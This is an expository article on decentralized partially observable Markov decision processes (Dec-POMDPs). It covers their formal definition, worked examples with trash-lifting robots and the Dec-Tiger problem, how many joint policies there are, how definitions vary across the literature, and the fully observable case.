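# Decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes: definition, full observation and finite horizons

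## What a Dec-POMDP is, starting from a single agent

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is a mathematical model of a team that acts over a sequence of steps. The team's members, called agents, share a single reward. Each agent chooses its actions based on its own incomplete observations, without knowing what the others have seen or done. An agent can be a robot, a sensor, a network router or a piece of software.

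The Dec-POMDP grew out of two older models for a single decision-maker. Operations researchers developed the Markov decision process (MDP) in the 1950s and its partially observable version (POMDP) in the 1960s. In the same years, economists such as Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied teams whose members hold different information, at first in problems with one round of decisions. A Dec-POMDP combines divided information with many rounds of decisions. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives examples such as robots that clear trash from an office without constant radio contact, and routers that can observe only their own queues. Some researchers use the model for planning, in which a computer is given all the probabilities and works out the team's behavior in advance. Others use it for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which the agents improve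 by trial and error.

### One agent that sees the state

A much simpler version of the office example has one robot and one trash can (the numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic short). The can is either full or empty. At each step, the robot either waits or lifts the can to empty it. If the robot waits, an empty can fills up with probability 0.3 and a full can stays full. If it lifts the can, the can is empty at the next step. The reward is 10 for lifting a full can, −5 for lifting an empty one, and 0 for waiting.

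A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $\Pr(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ from state $s$ after action $a$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent that sees the state therefore doesn't need to remember earlier states or actions. Its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, can map the current state directly to an action. When the number of steps is fixed, the policy may need a separate map for each step, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain.

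### One agent that sees part of it

Now suppose the robot cannot look into the can. It has a sensor that reads "full" or "empty" after each step and is right 80% of the time. Adding these observations and their probabilities to the MDP makes it a POMDP.

A single reading no longer settles what to do, and the robot does better to combine it with everything that came before. It can do so by keeping a belief, which is a probability distribution over states given its past actions and observations. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it gets the new belief $b'$ from the old belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

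$$b'(s') = \frac{\Pr(o \mid a,s')\sum_{s} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of the new state, the factor in front weights it by the probability of the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the can is full, and waits one step. Before it reads the sensor, the chance of a full can has risen to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The probability that the can is full and the sensor reads "full" is 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the probability that the can is empty and the sensor reads "full" is 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. A reading of "full" therefore raises the belief in a full can to 0.52/0.59, or about 0.88, while a reading of "empty" lowers it to about 0.32. Lifting has a positive expected reward when the belief is above one third. If the robot has two steps, its best plan is to wait,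 read the sensor and lift only on "full", for an expected total of 0.52 × 10 − 0.07 × 5 = 4.85.

The robot only has to remember its belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same predictions about the future, so a policy can map beliefs to actions. A team cannot simplify its policies in this way.

### Several agents and one reward

Now suppose there are two robots, and the can is too heavy for one to lift. If both robots lift, the team earns 10 for a full can and loses 5 for an empty one, as before. If only one lifts, the team loses 5, and what happens to the can next is the same as if neither had touched it. If both wait, the team earns nothing. The robots have no radio. Each has its own sensor, which is right 80% of the time, and the two sensors err independently.

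Oliehoek and Amato define a Dec-POMDP by nine parts, which one can write as $\langle D, S, A, T, R, \Omega, O, h, b_0 \rangle$:

- $D = \{1,\dots,n\}$ is the set of agents. It stays the same throughout, so nobody joins or drops out midway.
- $S$ is a finite set of states. A state has to contain whatever in the past still affects the future. If cans fill faster after a holiday, the state must record the holiday.
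- $A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$ is the set of joint actions. A joint action is a list with one action for each agent, and all agents choose at the same moment. Different agents can have different actions to choose from, but in the standard definition an agent's options do not change with the step or the state.
- $T$ is the transition function, which gives $\Pr(s' \mid s,a)$ for each joint action $a$. What one agent's action does can therefore depend on what the others do at that step. The probabilities themselves do not drift over time.
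- $R$ is the common reward, a single number $R(s,a)$ for the state and the joint action. This rules out private interests.
- $\Omega = \Omega_1 \times \dots \times \Omega_n$ is the set of joint observations, again lists with one entry for each agent. Agent $i$ receives entry $i$ and nothing else.
- $O$ is the observation function, which gives $\Pr(o \mid a,s')$, the probability of the whole list $o$ after joint action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Because it covers the whole list, the model allows correlated errors, as when the same fog blinds two cameras.
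- $h$ is the horizon, the number of steps for which the agents act.
- $b_0$ is the starting distribution, the probability of each state at step 0.

The definition does not fix how much the observations reveal about the state. At one extreme, each agent's own observation identifies the state. In other teams, the observations identify the state only when combined, and in others even the combined observations are not enough. The two robots, with their imperfect sensors, are of the last kind.

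At step $t$, the world is in state $s_t$. Each agent chooses an action based on what it remembers, and together these actions form the joint action $a_t$. The team earns $R(s_t,a_t)$. The world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ according to the probabilities in $T$, then produces a joint observation $o_{t+1}$ according to the probabilities in $O$. Each agent receives its own entry of $o_{t+1}$ and adds it to its memory. The run ends after $h$ steps.

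What agent $i$ remembers at step $t$ is its local history:

$$\theta_{i,t} = (a_{i,0},\, o_{i,1},\, \dots,\, a_{i,t-1},\, o_{i,t})$$

A local policy $\pi_i$ maps each local history to an action. A deterministic policy can use the observations alone, since the agent can work out its past actions from the policy and what it saw. A planner looks for a joint policy $\pi = \langle \pi_1,\dots,\pi_n \rangle$, which consists of one local policy per agent.

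A joint policy is much more restricted than a rule for a central controller. A controller that sees both robots' sensor readings would wait one step and then have both robots lift unless both sensors read "empty". No joint policy can do this, because a robot whose own sensor reads "empty" would have to lift when its partner's sensor reads "full" and wait otherwise, and it cannot tell these cases apart.

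### The value of a joint policy

The usual yardstick for a finite horizon is the expected sum of rewards:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; b_0,\pi\right]$$

To compute it, write $\bar{o}_t$ for the list of all agents' observation histories at step $t$. Once the policies are fixed, $\bar{o}_t$ determines the joint action $a_t = \pi(\bar{o}_t)$, and the state together with $\bar{o}_t$ forms an ordinary Markov chain. At the last step the value is simply the reward, $V^\pi(s_{h-1},\bar{o}_{h-1}) = R(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$. At every earlier step it is the reward now plus the average value of what may follow:

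$$V^\pi(s_t,\bar{o}_t) = R(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{s_{t+1}}\sum_{o_{t+1}} \Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\Pr(o_{t+1}\mid a_t,s_{t+1})\,V^\pi(s_{t+1},\bar{o}_{t+1})$$

Here $\bar{o}_{t+1}$ is $\bar{o}_t$ with the new observations appended. Working backwards to step 0 and averaging over the starting states with weights $b_0$ gives $V(\pi)$. Only a planner can use the formula, because its terms depend on the true state and every agent's history, and no agent knows all of these while it acts.

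Suppose the two robots have a horizon of two steps and the can has an even chance of starting full. An obvious plan is for both to wait, then for each to lift if its own sensor reads "full". If the can is full at the second step, both lift with probability 0.64 and exactly one lifts with probability 0.32, so the expected reward is 6.4 − 1.6 = 4.8. If it is empty, the expected reward is −1.8. At the first step, the plan is therefore worth 4.8 if the can is full and 0.3 × 4.8 − 0.7 × 1.8 = 0.18 if it is empty. The plan's value is the average of the two, 2.49.

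It is a poor plan. If both robots wait and then lift regardless of their sensor readings, a can that starts full yields 10 and one that starts empty yields −0.5, so the policy's value is 4.75. No joint policy does better from this start. The sensors do provide useful information, since a controller that saw both readings would get 5.61. But a robot that acts on its own reading is harder for its partner to predict, and here the loss from lifting alone outweighs the benefit of using the reading.

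The best plan also depends on the starting distribution. If the can is certain to be empty at the start, lifting regardless of the sensors loses 0.5 on average, and the best plan becomes for each robot to follow its own sensor, which earns 0.18 on average. Agents that cannot see their starting state need a policy that suits the whole distribution, whereas an agent in an MDP sees its starting state and can adjust.

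### Why no agent can keep the team's belief

A robot in a team cannot update a belief the way the single robot did. That update needs the action and the observation, which for a team are the joint action and the joint observation, and each robot knows only its own entry in each.

Suppose both robots have waited once and the first robot's sensor reads "full". Given only the first robot's evidence, the probability that the can is full is 0.88. The pooled belief, which uses both readings, is 0.97 if the partner also read "full" and 0.65 if the partner read "empty", but the first robot does not know which the partner read. A step later, if the partner acts on its readings, the first robot also does not know whether its partner lifted, so it may not know whether the two of them have just emptied the can.

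The first robot could average over what its partner may have seen. If it knows the partner's policy, it can compute, for example, that the partner's sensor also read "full" with probability 0.73. Oliehoek and Amato discuss several such beliefs, which cover the other agents' histories or future behavior as well as the state. These beliefs are useful for what-if reasoning during planning, but the model alone does not provide them, because they all depend on the other agents' policies, which the planner has to find.

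A belief about the state alone would not be enough in any case, because the best action also depends on what the partner does. Take the same first robot at the last step, with its belief of 0.88 about the can. If the partner follows its own sensor, the robot should lift, since lifting has an expected reward of 5.6 and waiting has −3.6. If the partner always waits, the robot should wait too, since lifting gives a reward of −5 for certain and waiting gives 0.

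If each agent models its partners explicitly, the partners model that agent in return, which leads to an endless nesting of beliefs about beliefs (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2008, *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*). In a Dec-POMDP, the planner avoids this regress by choosing all the policies together. However, the policies in general have to work on full local histories, whose number grows exponentially with the number of steps. Oliehoek and Amato know of no summary that could replace these histories in general without some loss of reward, the way a belief replaces them in a POMDP. Some methods merge histories with no loss, but only histories that meet a special condition. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration*, accept a loss and give each agent a small fixed memory, which may not be enough for the best overall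 policy.

### Why the team need not toss coins

A team with a common reward and a finite horizon always has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic, meaning that each agent's history fixes its action. The team therefore never needs to randomize, unlike players in many games, who benefit from being unpredictable.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove this as follows. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are only finitely many deterministic joint policies, so one of them has the highest value. If agents randomize as they act, a theorem that the game theorist Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 shows that each agent can instead draw one complete deterministic policy before the run and follow it, without changing the probability of reaching each situation. Once every agent has drawn a policy, the team is following a deterministic joint policy. The value of the randomized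 joint policy is therefore a weighted average of the values of deterministic ones, so it cannot exceed the highest of those values.

For example, suppose that after waiting, each robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to lift. The four equally likely outcomes are worth 4.75, −5, −5 and 0, an average of about −1.31. The team can instead pick the outcome worth 4.75.

The argument assumes that agents remember their whole history and share a common reward. Randomization is still useful in practice. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that policy gradient methods, an important family of learning methods, need stochastic policies because they improve a policy by making small changes to its action probabilities.

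### What the nine parts leave out

A reader who had only the tuple could not tell what the agents know. Most of that comes from conventions around it.

Planning researchers assume that the model is known. In the setting of Oliehoek and colleagues, a central planner has the complete model, computes a joint policy offline and gives it to the agents. During execution, each agent knows only the joint policy and its own history. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, make the slightly stronger assumption that the model is common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. So "decentralized" describes how the team acts, not who does the planning. Researchers in reinforcement learning drop the assumption of a known model but often still combine centralized training with decentralized execution. Amato writes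 that in the most common arrangement, agents may use any available information during training, including the true state and each other's policies, but only their own observations afterwards.

The agents do not see each other's actions or the reward. If a robot lifted the can and then saw a reward of 10, it would learn that the can had been full and that its partner had lifted too. Oliehoek and Amato want all such information to come through the observations, so that the planner can account for it. A modeler who wants the agents to see their rewards can include the reward in each observation. Planning does not require the agents to see the reward, because policies are chosen by their expected rewards. In reinforcement learning, agents usually do receive the reward, because they have to learn from it.

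The tuple has no separate component for messages, but agents can still communicate through their actions and observations. In Oliehoek and Amato's example, one agent can mark a blackboard and another can observe the mark. The mark has no built-in meaning. It comes to mean "my sensor read full" only if the planner finds a pair of policies that use it that way. Marking the blackboard takes up a step, like any other action.

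If the robots had a free and perfect radio and told each other everything, their problem would be different and usually easier, but the list of agents, states, actions, probabilities and rewards would be the same. *Dec-POMDPs as Non-Observable MDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2014) distinguishes the two problems by splitting the definition in two. One half describes the environment, with the nine parts above. The other describes the agents' internal states, how they update them, and any extra information they get from outside the environment. A Dec-POMDP then consists of an environment, agents that get no extra information, and a criterion such as the expected sum of rewards. The designer leaves the internal states, updates and policies unspecified, and the planner chooses them.

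### Variants in the literature

Published definitions of a Dec-POMDP differ. The name comes from Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, who write out the two-agent case in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. Their process starts in a single known state $s_0$, and the reward can depend on the next state as well as the current one. Their tuple includes a number $K$, because they study the problem's computational complexity by asking a yes-or-no question, whether some joint policy has an expected total reward of at least $K$. They also require the horizon to be smaller than the number of states, a condition they call unusual but need for their proof.

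Assuming a known start state and letting the reward depend on the next state both make little difference. If the start state is drawn from a distribution, one can add a new state from which the first step leads to the real starting states with the right probabilities. This adds one step to the process. A reward that depends on the next state can be replaced by its average over next states, because no agent observes the reward.

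Pynadath and Tambe's team model looks less similar. Its tuple includes a set of "belief states" for each agent, and policies map these to actions. A belief state here is the agent's internal state in any form, not necessarily a probability distribution over world states as in a POMDP. With the perfect memory that Pynadath and Tambe assume, it is the agent's history. Their fuller version splits each step into a communication phase and an action phase, and adds explicit messages, which arrive instantly and without error but can reduce the team's reward. Without messages, and with observation histories as the belief states, the model is a Dec-POMDP.

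Papers on reinforcement learning often put a discount factor $\gamma$ in the tuple where planners put a horizon. Each later reward is multiplied by another factor of $\gamma$, so an infinite sum of bounded rewards stays finite when $\gamma < 1$. Amato's current definition includes both, though Amato notes that people typically use only one, with either a finite horizon and $\gamma = 1$ or an infinite horizon and $\gamma < 1$. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *SIDE*, use $\gamma$ and an infinite sum, with no horizon or starting distribution. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same structure but allows $\gamma = 1$, in which case the infinite sum may not be finite. In *Coordination Matters* (2026), the tuple has no horizon, but the sum of rewards stops at step $T-1$. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent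 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists $\gamma$ and no horizon. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) has a horizon and a starting distribution but no $\gamma$.

| Source | Start | Horizon in the tuple | Discount in the tuple | Observation before the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | one known state | yes | no | no |
| Pynadath and Tambe | not in the tuple | no | no | yes |
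| Oliehoek and Amato, 2016 | distribution | yes | no | no |
| Amato | distribution | yes | yes | no |
| Sinha and colleagues | distribution over states and first observations | yes | no | yes |
| *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* | distribution | yes | no | yes |
| *Coordination Matters* | not in the tuple | no | yes | yes |
| Xu and colleagues | not in the tuple | no | yes | not specified |

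The last column shows an easily overlooked difference in when agents receive their first observation. In one convention, they take their first action with an empty history and receive an observation afterwards. In the other, each agent receives an observation of the starting state before acting. Oliehoek and colleagues include a first observation in their histories but define it as empty, so their model follows the first convention even though their notation looks like the second.

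The difference is clearest with a horizon of one step. Without a first observation, a plan is a single joint action, whereas with one, each agent can respond to a private signal, as in the problems team theory began with. A single robot strong enough to lift the can alone, starting at even odds, would raise its expected reward from 2.5 to 3.5 by reading its sensor first. But the pair of robots gains nothing, because its best plan is still to lift whatever the sensors read. A modeler can convert between the two conventions by adding an idle opening step that produces the first observations, or by making the first observation blank.

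The observation function also differs. In the definition used by Xu and colleagues and in several other learning papers, each agent's observation depends only on the state and on which agent is observing. Taken literally, this excludes sensing actions, where what an agent observes depends on what it has just done, and errors that agents have in common. Both can be represented if the state also records the last joint action and whatever caused the shared error. This makes the state set larger but leaves the range of problems that can be represented unchanged.

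A more serious issue is that *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines policies that use only the agent's current observation. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. Memoryless policies do well when the current observation already reveals what matters, or when the history adds nothing useful.

### One agent, or several rewards

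When $n = 1$, a Dec-POMDP is a POMDP, since a joint action is one action and a joint observation is one observation. With only one agent, the local history contains everything the belief update needs, so the agent can compute the belief. If each observation also identifies the state, the agent doesn't need the belief, and the model is an MDP. Any result that holds for every Dec-POMDP therefore also holds for every POMDP and MDP. Methods for POMDPs and MDPs are harder to extend to Dec-POMDPs, because many of them rely on the belief.

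Replacing the common reward $R$ by a separate reward $R_i$ for each agent gives a partially observable stochastic game. The states, transitions, observations and histories stay the same, and so do the calculations of their probabilities, but the meaning of a solution changes. Suppose the two robots belong to different companies. If both lift, each company gains 10 for a full can and loses 5 for an empty one. If only one lifts, its company loses 5 and the other company loses 1. Suppose also that the can is equally likely to be full or empty at the start, and that both robots have waited one step. If the other robot lifts whatever its sensor reads, then doing the same is best. Even after a reading of "empty", lifting loses only about 0.24 on average, while waiting loses 1. If the other robot always waits, waiting is best. So it is a Nash equilibrium for both robots to lift whatever their sensors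 read, and another for both always to wait. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

Both are also equilibria when the robots share a reward, and a planner that improves one robot's policy at a time can get stuck at the one where both wait. But a team can compare the two by their value $V(\pi)$, which is 4.75 for the better one and 0 for the other. With separate rewards, the agents may rank the equilibria differently, and then there is no best joint policy. Oliehoek and Amato add that a game with separate rewards is only guaranteed to have an equilibrium if the agents may randomize, whereas a common reward guarantees a deterministic solution.

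## Two agents and a tiger: the definition worked in numbers

The tiger problem is about how much information to gather before acting. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) described it for a single agent. The agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. It can open a door or listen. Listening carries a small penalty and identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the two doors at random and the problem continues.

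Kaelbling (1998) sets the rewards at 10 for opening the door to the treasure, −100 for opening the door to the tiger and −1 for listening. Suppose the agent has one action left and believes with probability $b$ that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door is worth $10b - 100(1-b)$, which is more than the −1 for listening only if $b$ is above 0.90. One sound from the left raises $b$ from 0.5 to 0.85, which is still below that threshold. Two sounds from the left raise it to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. With three steps, the agent's best plan is to listen twice and then open a door only if the two sounds agree, which gives an expected total reward of 2.72.

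In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003), Nair, Tambe and colleagues added a second agent to the tiger problem. Their version, usually called Dec-Tiger, is now a standard test problem for Dec-POMDP planners. It is small enough to solve by hand for a few steps.

### The complete tuple

In the notation of the nine-part definition, Dec-Tiger consists of:

- $D = \{1,2\}$, the two agents.
- $S$ = {tiger left, tiger right}.
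- $A_i$ = {listen, open left, open right} for each agent, which makes nine joint actions.
- $T$: if both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is. After any other joint action, it is behind either door with probability 0.5.
- $R$: the table below.
- $\Omega_i$ = {hear left, hear right} for each agent, which makes four joint observations.
- $O$: if both agents listened, each hears the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If either opened a door, each hears left or right with probability 0.5, whatever the state.
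- $h$: the number of steps, from one to four in what follows.
- $b_0$: probability 0.5 for each state.

| Joint action | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| One opens left, the other opens right | −100 | −100 |
| One opens left, the other listens | −101 | +9 |
| One opens right, the other listens | +9 | −101 |

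Most of these rewards are the sum of what two single agents would get. For example, if one agent opens the treasure's door while the other listens, the team earns 10 − 1 = 9. There are two exceptions. If both agents open the tiger's door, the team loses 50 instead of 200, because Nair and colleagues assume that the agents are harmed less when they face the tiger together. If they open different doors, the team loses 100 instead of 90.

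The agents also affect each other through the reset. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the listener hears a random sound that it can't tell apart from a real one, so it may keep counting sounds from before the tiger moved. The agent that opened the door doesn't learn what was behind it either, since it doesn't see the reward. Oliehoek and colleagues concede that it would arguably be more natural to end the run when a door opens, or to let the agents observe what they found.

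### One step, then two

With one step, the agents act before they have heard anything. Their best choice is for both to listen, which gives the team −2. If both open the same door, the team gets 20 or −50 with equal probability, an average of −15. If one opens a door and the other listens, the average is −46, and if they open different doors, they lose 100 for certain.

With two steps, opening a door at the first step gives an expected reward of −15 at best, and the sounds that follow carry no information. So both agents should listen first, for a reward of −2. The remaining question is how each should act on the one sound it then hears.

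Suppose each agent trusts its own sound and opens the opposite door. Both are right with probability 0.85² = 0.7225 and both are wrong with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. With the remaining probability, 0.255, they have heard different sides and open different doors. The second step is then worth

$$0.7225 \times 20 - 0.0225 \times 50 - 0.255 \times 100 = -12.175$$

If one agent opens the door opposite the sound it heard and the other listens, the second step is worth 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5. If the first agent opens a door only after one particular sound, say the right door after hearing left, and the other always listens, the step is worth −4.75. If both listen again, it is worth −2. No other pair of rules does better, so the best total for two steps is −4.

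If both agents open the right-hand door, the team's expected reward is $20b - 50(1-b)$, which is better than the −2 for both listening once $b$ exceeds about 0.69. If only one opens it and the other listens, the expected reward is $9b - 101(1-b)$, which is better than −2 only when $b$ is above 0.90, the same threshold as for the single agent. After one sound, an agent's belief is 0.85, which is high enough to make opening a door worthwhile if its partner opens the same one, but not if its partner listens. However, the probability that its partner has heard the same side is only 0.745.

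Nair and colleagues also tried a second reward table, in which the agents lose nothing if both open the right-hand door and find the tiger there. Opening that door together is then worth 10 on average, and doing so twice is worth 20. Listening twice still gives −4, and neither agent can improve on that by changing only its own policy. The researchers' search method, which improves one agent's policy at a time, sometimes got stuck on listening twice.

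### Three steps

With three steps, each agent can listen twice, then open a door if its two sounds match and listen again if they differ. At the third step, each agent opens the correct door with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, opens the tiger's door with probability 0.15² = 0.0225 and listens with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255. The two agents' sounds are independent given the state, so the probability of each combination of actions is the product of the two actions' probabilities, doubled if the actions differ because either agent could take either one.

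| What happens at the third step | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the correct door | 0.5220 | +20 | +10.440 |
| One opens the correct door, the other listens | 0.3685 | +9 | +3.316 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.130 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.251 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.159 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.025 |

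The contributions add to 9.191. Subtracting 4 for the two rounds of listening gives 5.191. The value formula for joint policies gives the same result; the table only groups the histories that lead to the same reward.

Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012), in *MAA*, and Oliehoek and colleagues both found by exact search that no joint policy does better. Nair and colleagues had reported a best value of −6 for three steps, which the team gets by listening three times, but this is too low for the rewards and probabilities they published.

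In this policy, each agent does what a single agent would do if it were alone with the doors. Two single agents with separate pairs of doors would earn 2 × 2.72 = 5.44 in total. The team earns slightly less because of the two exceptions in the reward table. The agents open different doors with probability 0.0325, which lowers the total by 10 each time, or 0.325 on average. They both open the tiger's door with probability 0.0005, which raises the total by 150 each time, or 0.076 on average. The team therefore earns 5.44 − 0.325 + 0.076 = 5.191.

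Adding a fourth step lowers the expected total reward. The best policy that Oliehoek and colleagues found is to listen three times and open a door only if all three sounds agree, for a total of 4.80. The third sound raises the expected reward of the last step from 9.19 to 10.80, but listening for it reduces the total by 2. The agents cannot stop after three steps, because the model requires an action at every step, and the one with the smallest penalty is for both to listen. If they opened a door at the third step as before and listened at the fourth, they would get only 3.19. The best action after two matching sounds therefore depends on how many steps remain.

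### What better information would be worth

The team's rewards are low partly because the agents hear badly and partly because neither knows what the other has heard. Comparing teams that have the same doors and rewards but different information can separate the two causes.

Suppose first that the agents can tell each other what they heard, instantly and at no cost. This is the pooled problem, in which the team is in effect a single agent with a POMDP. With two steps, the agents listen and then compare sounds. If the sounds agree, which happens with probability 0.745, both agents open the opposite door. If not, the sounds cancel out and both agents listen again. The total is

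$$-2 + 0.7225 \times 20 - 0.0225 \times 50 - 0.255 \times 2 = 10.815$$

Now suppose the agents can see where the tiger is before every action. They open the correct door together each time and earn 20 per step, or 40 in total.

| What the agents know when they act | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Their own sounds | −4 | 5.191 |
| Their own sounds, and their partner's one step late | −4 | 8.815 |
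| Both agents' sounds (pooled) | 10.815 | 13.015 |
| Where the tiger is | 40 | 60 |

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the values come in this order in every Dec-POMDP, although some may be equal. A team can always ignore extra information, so having it cannot make the team do worse. In the second row, a two-step team gains nothing because each agent receives its partner's only useful sound too late. The agents in a three-step team can compare their first sounds before the last action and open a door together if those sounds matched, whatever each has heard since.

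With two steps, imperfect sensing lowers the team's expected reward by 40 − 10.815 = 29.185, even if the agents share everything they hear. Most of this loss, 22, comes from the first step, when they have not heard anything yet and get −2 instead of 20. Errors in what they hear account for the other 7.185.

Keeping the sounds separate lowers the value by a further 10.815 − (−4) = 14.815. Sharing them would give the agents more evidence about the tiger and let them act together. To see how much each matters, suppose both agents hear only the first agent's sound. Each then has one sound as evidence but knows what the other heard. Both open the door opposite the sound, which is worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5 at the second step and 7.5 in total. So 11.5 of the 14.815 comes from having a signal in common, and only 3.315 from the second sound.

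A team can therefore do better with less information about the state. Two independent sounds give more information about the tiger than one sound that both agents hear, but the agents earn −4 with independent sounds and 7.5 with a shared one. Nair and colleagues note that practical work with such models often assumes independent observations. In the tiger problem, that assumption makes coordination harder.

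The two causes also interact. Not knowing the partner's observation lowers the team's reward here only because the agents can hear different things. If listening were always accurate, each agent would know what its partner had heard, and the team would earn −2 + 20 = 18 with or without sharing observations.

With three steps, the gap in expected reward between acting on separate sounds and acting on pooled sounds shrinks from 14.815 to 7.824. Each agent may now hear two matching sounds, and these are enough to justify opening a door even if its partner listens.

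### How many policies there are

A planner could in principle find the best joint policy by trying every one. A deterministic policy gives one action for each observation history. With two steps, an agent chooses one action for the start, one for after it hears left and one for after it hears right. With three actions available, there are 3³ = 27 policies per agent and 27² = 729 joint policies.

In general, an agent with $|\Omega_i|$ possible observations has $|\Omega_i|^t$ observation histories at step $t$. Over $h$ steps, the number of histories is

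$$1 + |\Omega_i| + |\Omega_i|^2 + \dots + |\Omega_i|^{h-1} = \frac{|\Omega_i|^h - 1}{|\Omega_i| - 1}$$

as long as there are at least two observations. The agent can choose any of its $|A_i|$ actions after each history, independently of its choices after the others, so it has $|A_i|$ raised to this power many policies. Any policy of one agent can go with any policy of another, so the number of joint policies is the product over all agents:

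$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} |A_i|^{\frac{|\Omega_i|^h - 1}{|\Omega_i| - 1}}$$

In Dec-Tiger, each agent has $2^h - 1$ histories and therefore $3^{2^h-1}$ policies.

| Steps | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 6 | 63 | about 10³⁰ | about 10⁶⁰ |

The number of policies is doubly exponential in the horizon, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. This is because a longer policy consists of a first action and, for each observation that may follow, a complete policy for the remaining steps. An agent with $N$ policies for $h$ steps therefore has $3N^2$ policies for $h+1$ steps. Nair and colleagues searched all the joint policies for three steps and stopped there. A computer that checked a million joint policies per second would need about six and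 a half years for four steps.

The count would be higher still if policies also took the agent's own past actions as input. An agent in Dec-Tiger would then have 2,187 two-step policies instead of 27. Most of these would differ only in what to do after actions the agent never takes.

The number of joint policies does not depend on the number of states. Oliehoek and Amato list a four-state version of the recycling robots problem that has as many joint policies as Dec-Tiger, because its agents also have three actions and two observations each. In another standard problem, two robots with four actions and five observations each push boxes around a grid. They have about 17 million joint policies for two steps and about 7 × 10¹⁸⁷ for four.

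A problem with more policies is not always harder in practice. Sinha and colleagues found that the box-pushing robots can do well by reacting only to their current observations, while the tiger agents need memory. Over 20 steps of Dec-Tiger, their method earned −31.77 with one memory state per agent, which means no memory, and 31.58 with three.

The number of joint policies also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, reduce this growth for teams of interchangeable agents, where only the number of agents following each policy matters. In their example, twelve such agents with eight policies each have about 69 billion joint policies, but there are only 50,388 ways to divide the agents among the policies. The two tiger agents are interchangeable too, so a planner could check 378 combinations for two steps instead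 of 729. The number of policies per agent remains doubly exponential in the horizon.

The pooled problem has more policies than the separate one. A controller that hears both agents' sounds has nine joint actions to choose from at the start and after each of the four joint observations, which makes 9⁵ = 59,049 policies for two steps. But it can find the best joint action for each joint observation separately, without checking every policy, because its choice after one observation doesn't restrict its choice after another. A planner for separate agents cannot do this, because an agent that has heard left must act the same way whatever its partner has heard.

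## Two robots that both see the whole grid: the fully observed case

If both agents in the tiger problem could see where the tiger is, neither would need to know what its partner had heard. In general, when each agent's own observation identifies the state, the team's problem reduces to an MDP.

In a small example, two robots must meet on a grid of two rows and two columns. At each step, each robot stays where it is or moves one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall does nothing. Moves never fail, and the robots can share a cell or pass each other. The team receives a reward of −1 for each step that begins with the robots apart. The state is the pair of positions, so there are 16 states. Each robot has five actions, so there are 25 joint actions. Both robots see both positions at every step, including the first. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein,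 2004) uses a similar meeting problem as its running example, but in that version the robots can fail to move and cannot see each other.

### The formal test

Goldman and Zilberstein call a Dec-POMDP fully observable if each agent $i$ has a function $F_i : \Omega_i \to S$ that gives the correct state whenever the observation has positive probability. In the notation of the nine-part definition, for every joint action $a$, state $s'$ and joint observation $o$,

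$$O(o \mid a, s') > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; F_i(o_i) = s' \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

The agents can have different functions from observations to states. One robot may receive coordinates and the other a picture from a ceiling camera, as long as each can work out both positions from what it receives. A robot that sees only its own position does not meet this condition. When it is in the top left cell, its partner may be in any of the four cells, so the same observation fits four states, and a function can return only one state for each observation.

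With more than one agent, we can test each agent's observation separately, as above, or test all the observations together by looking for a function $J$ with $J(o_1,\dots,o_n) = s'$. A team that passes the individual test also passes the joint test, because $J$ can use the first agent's observation and ignore the others. The converse is false, and passing only the joint test may not help the team at all.

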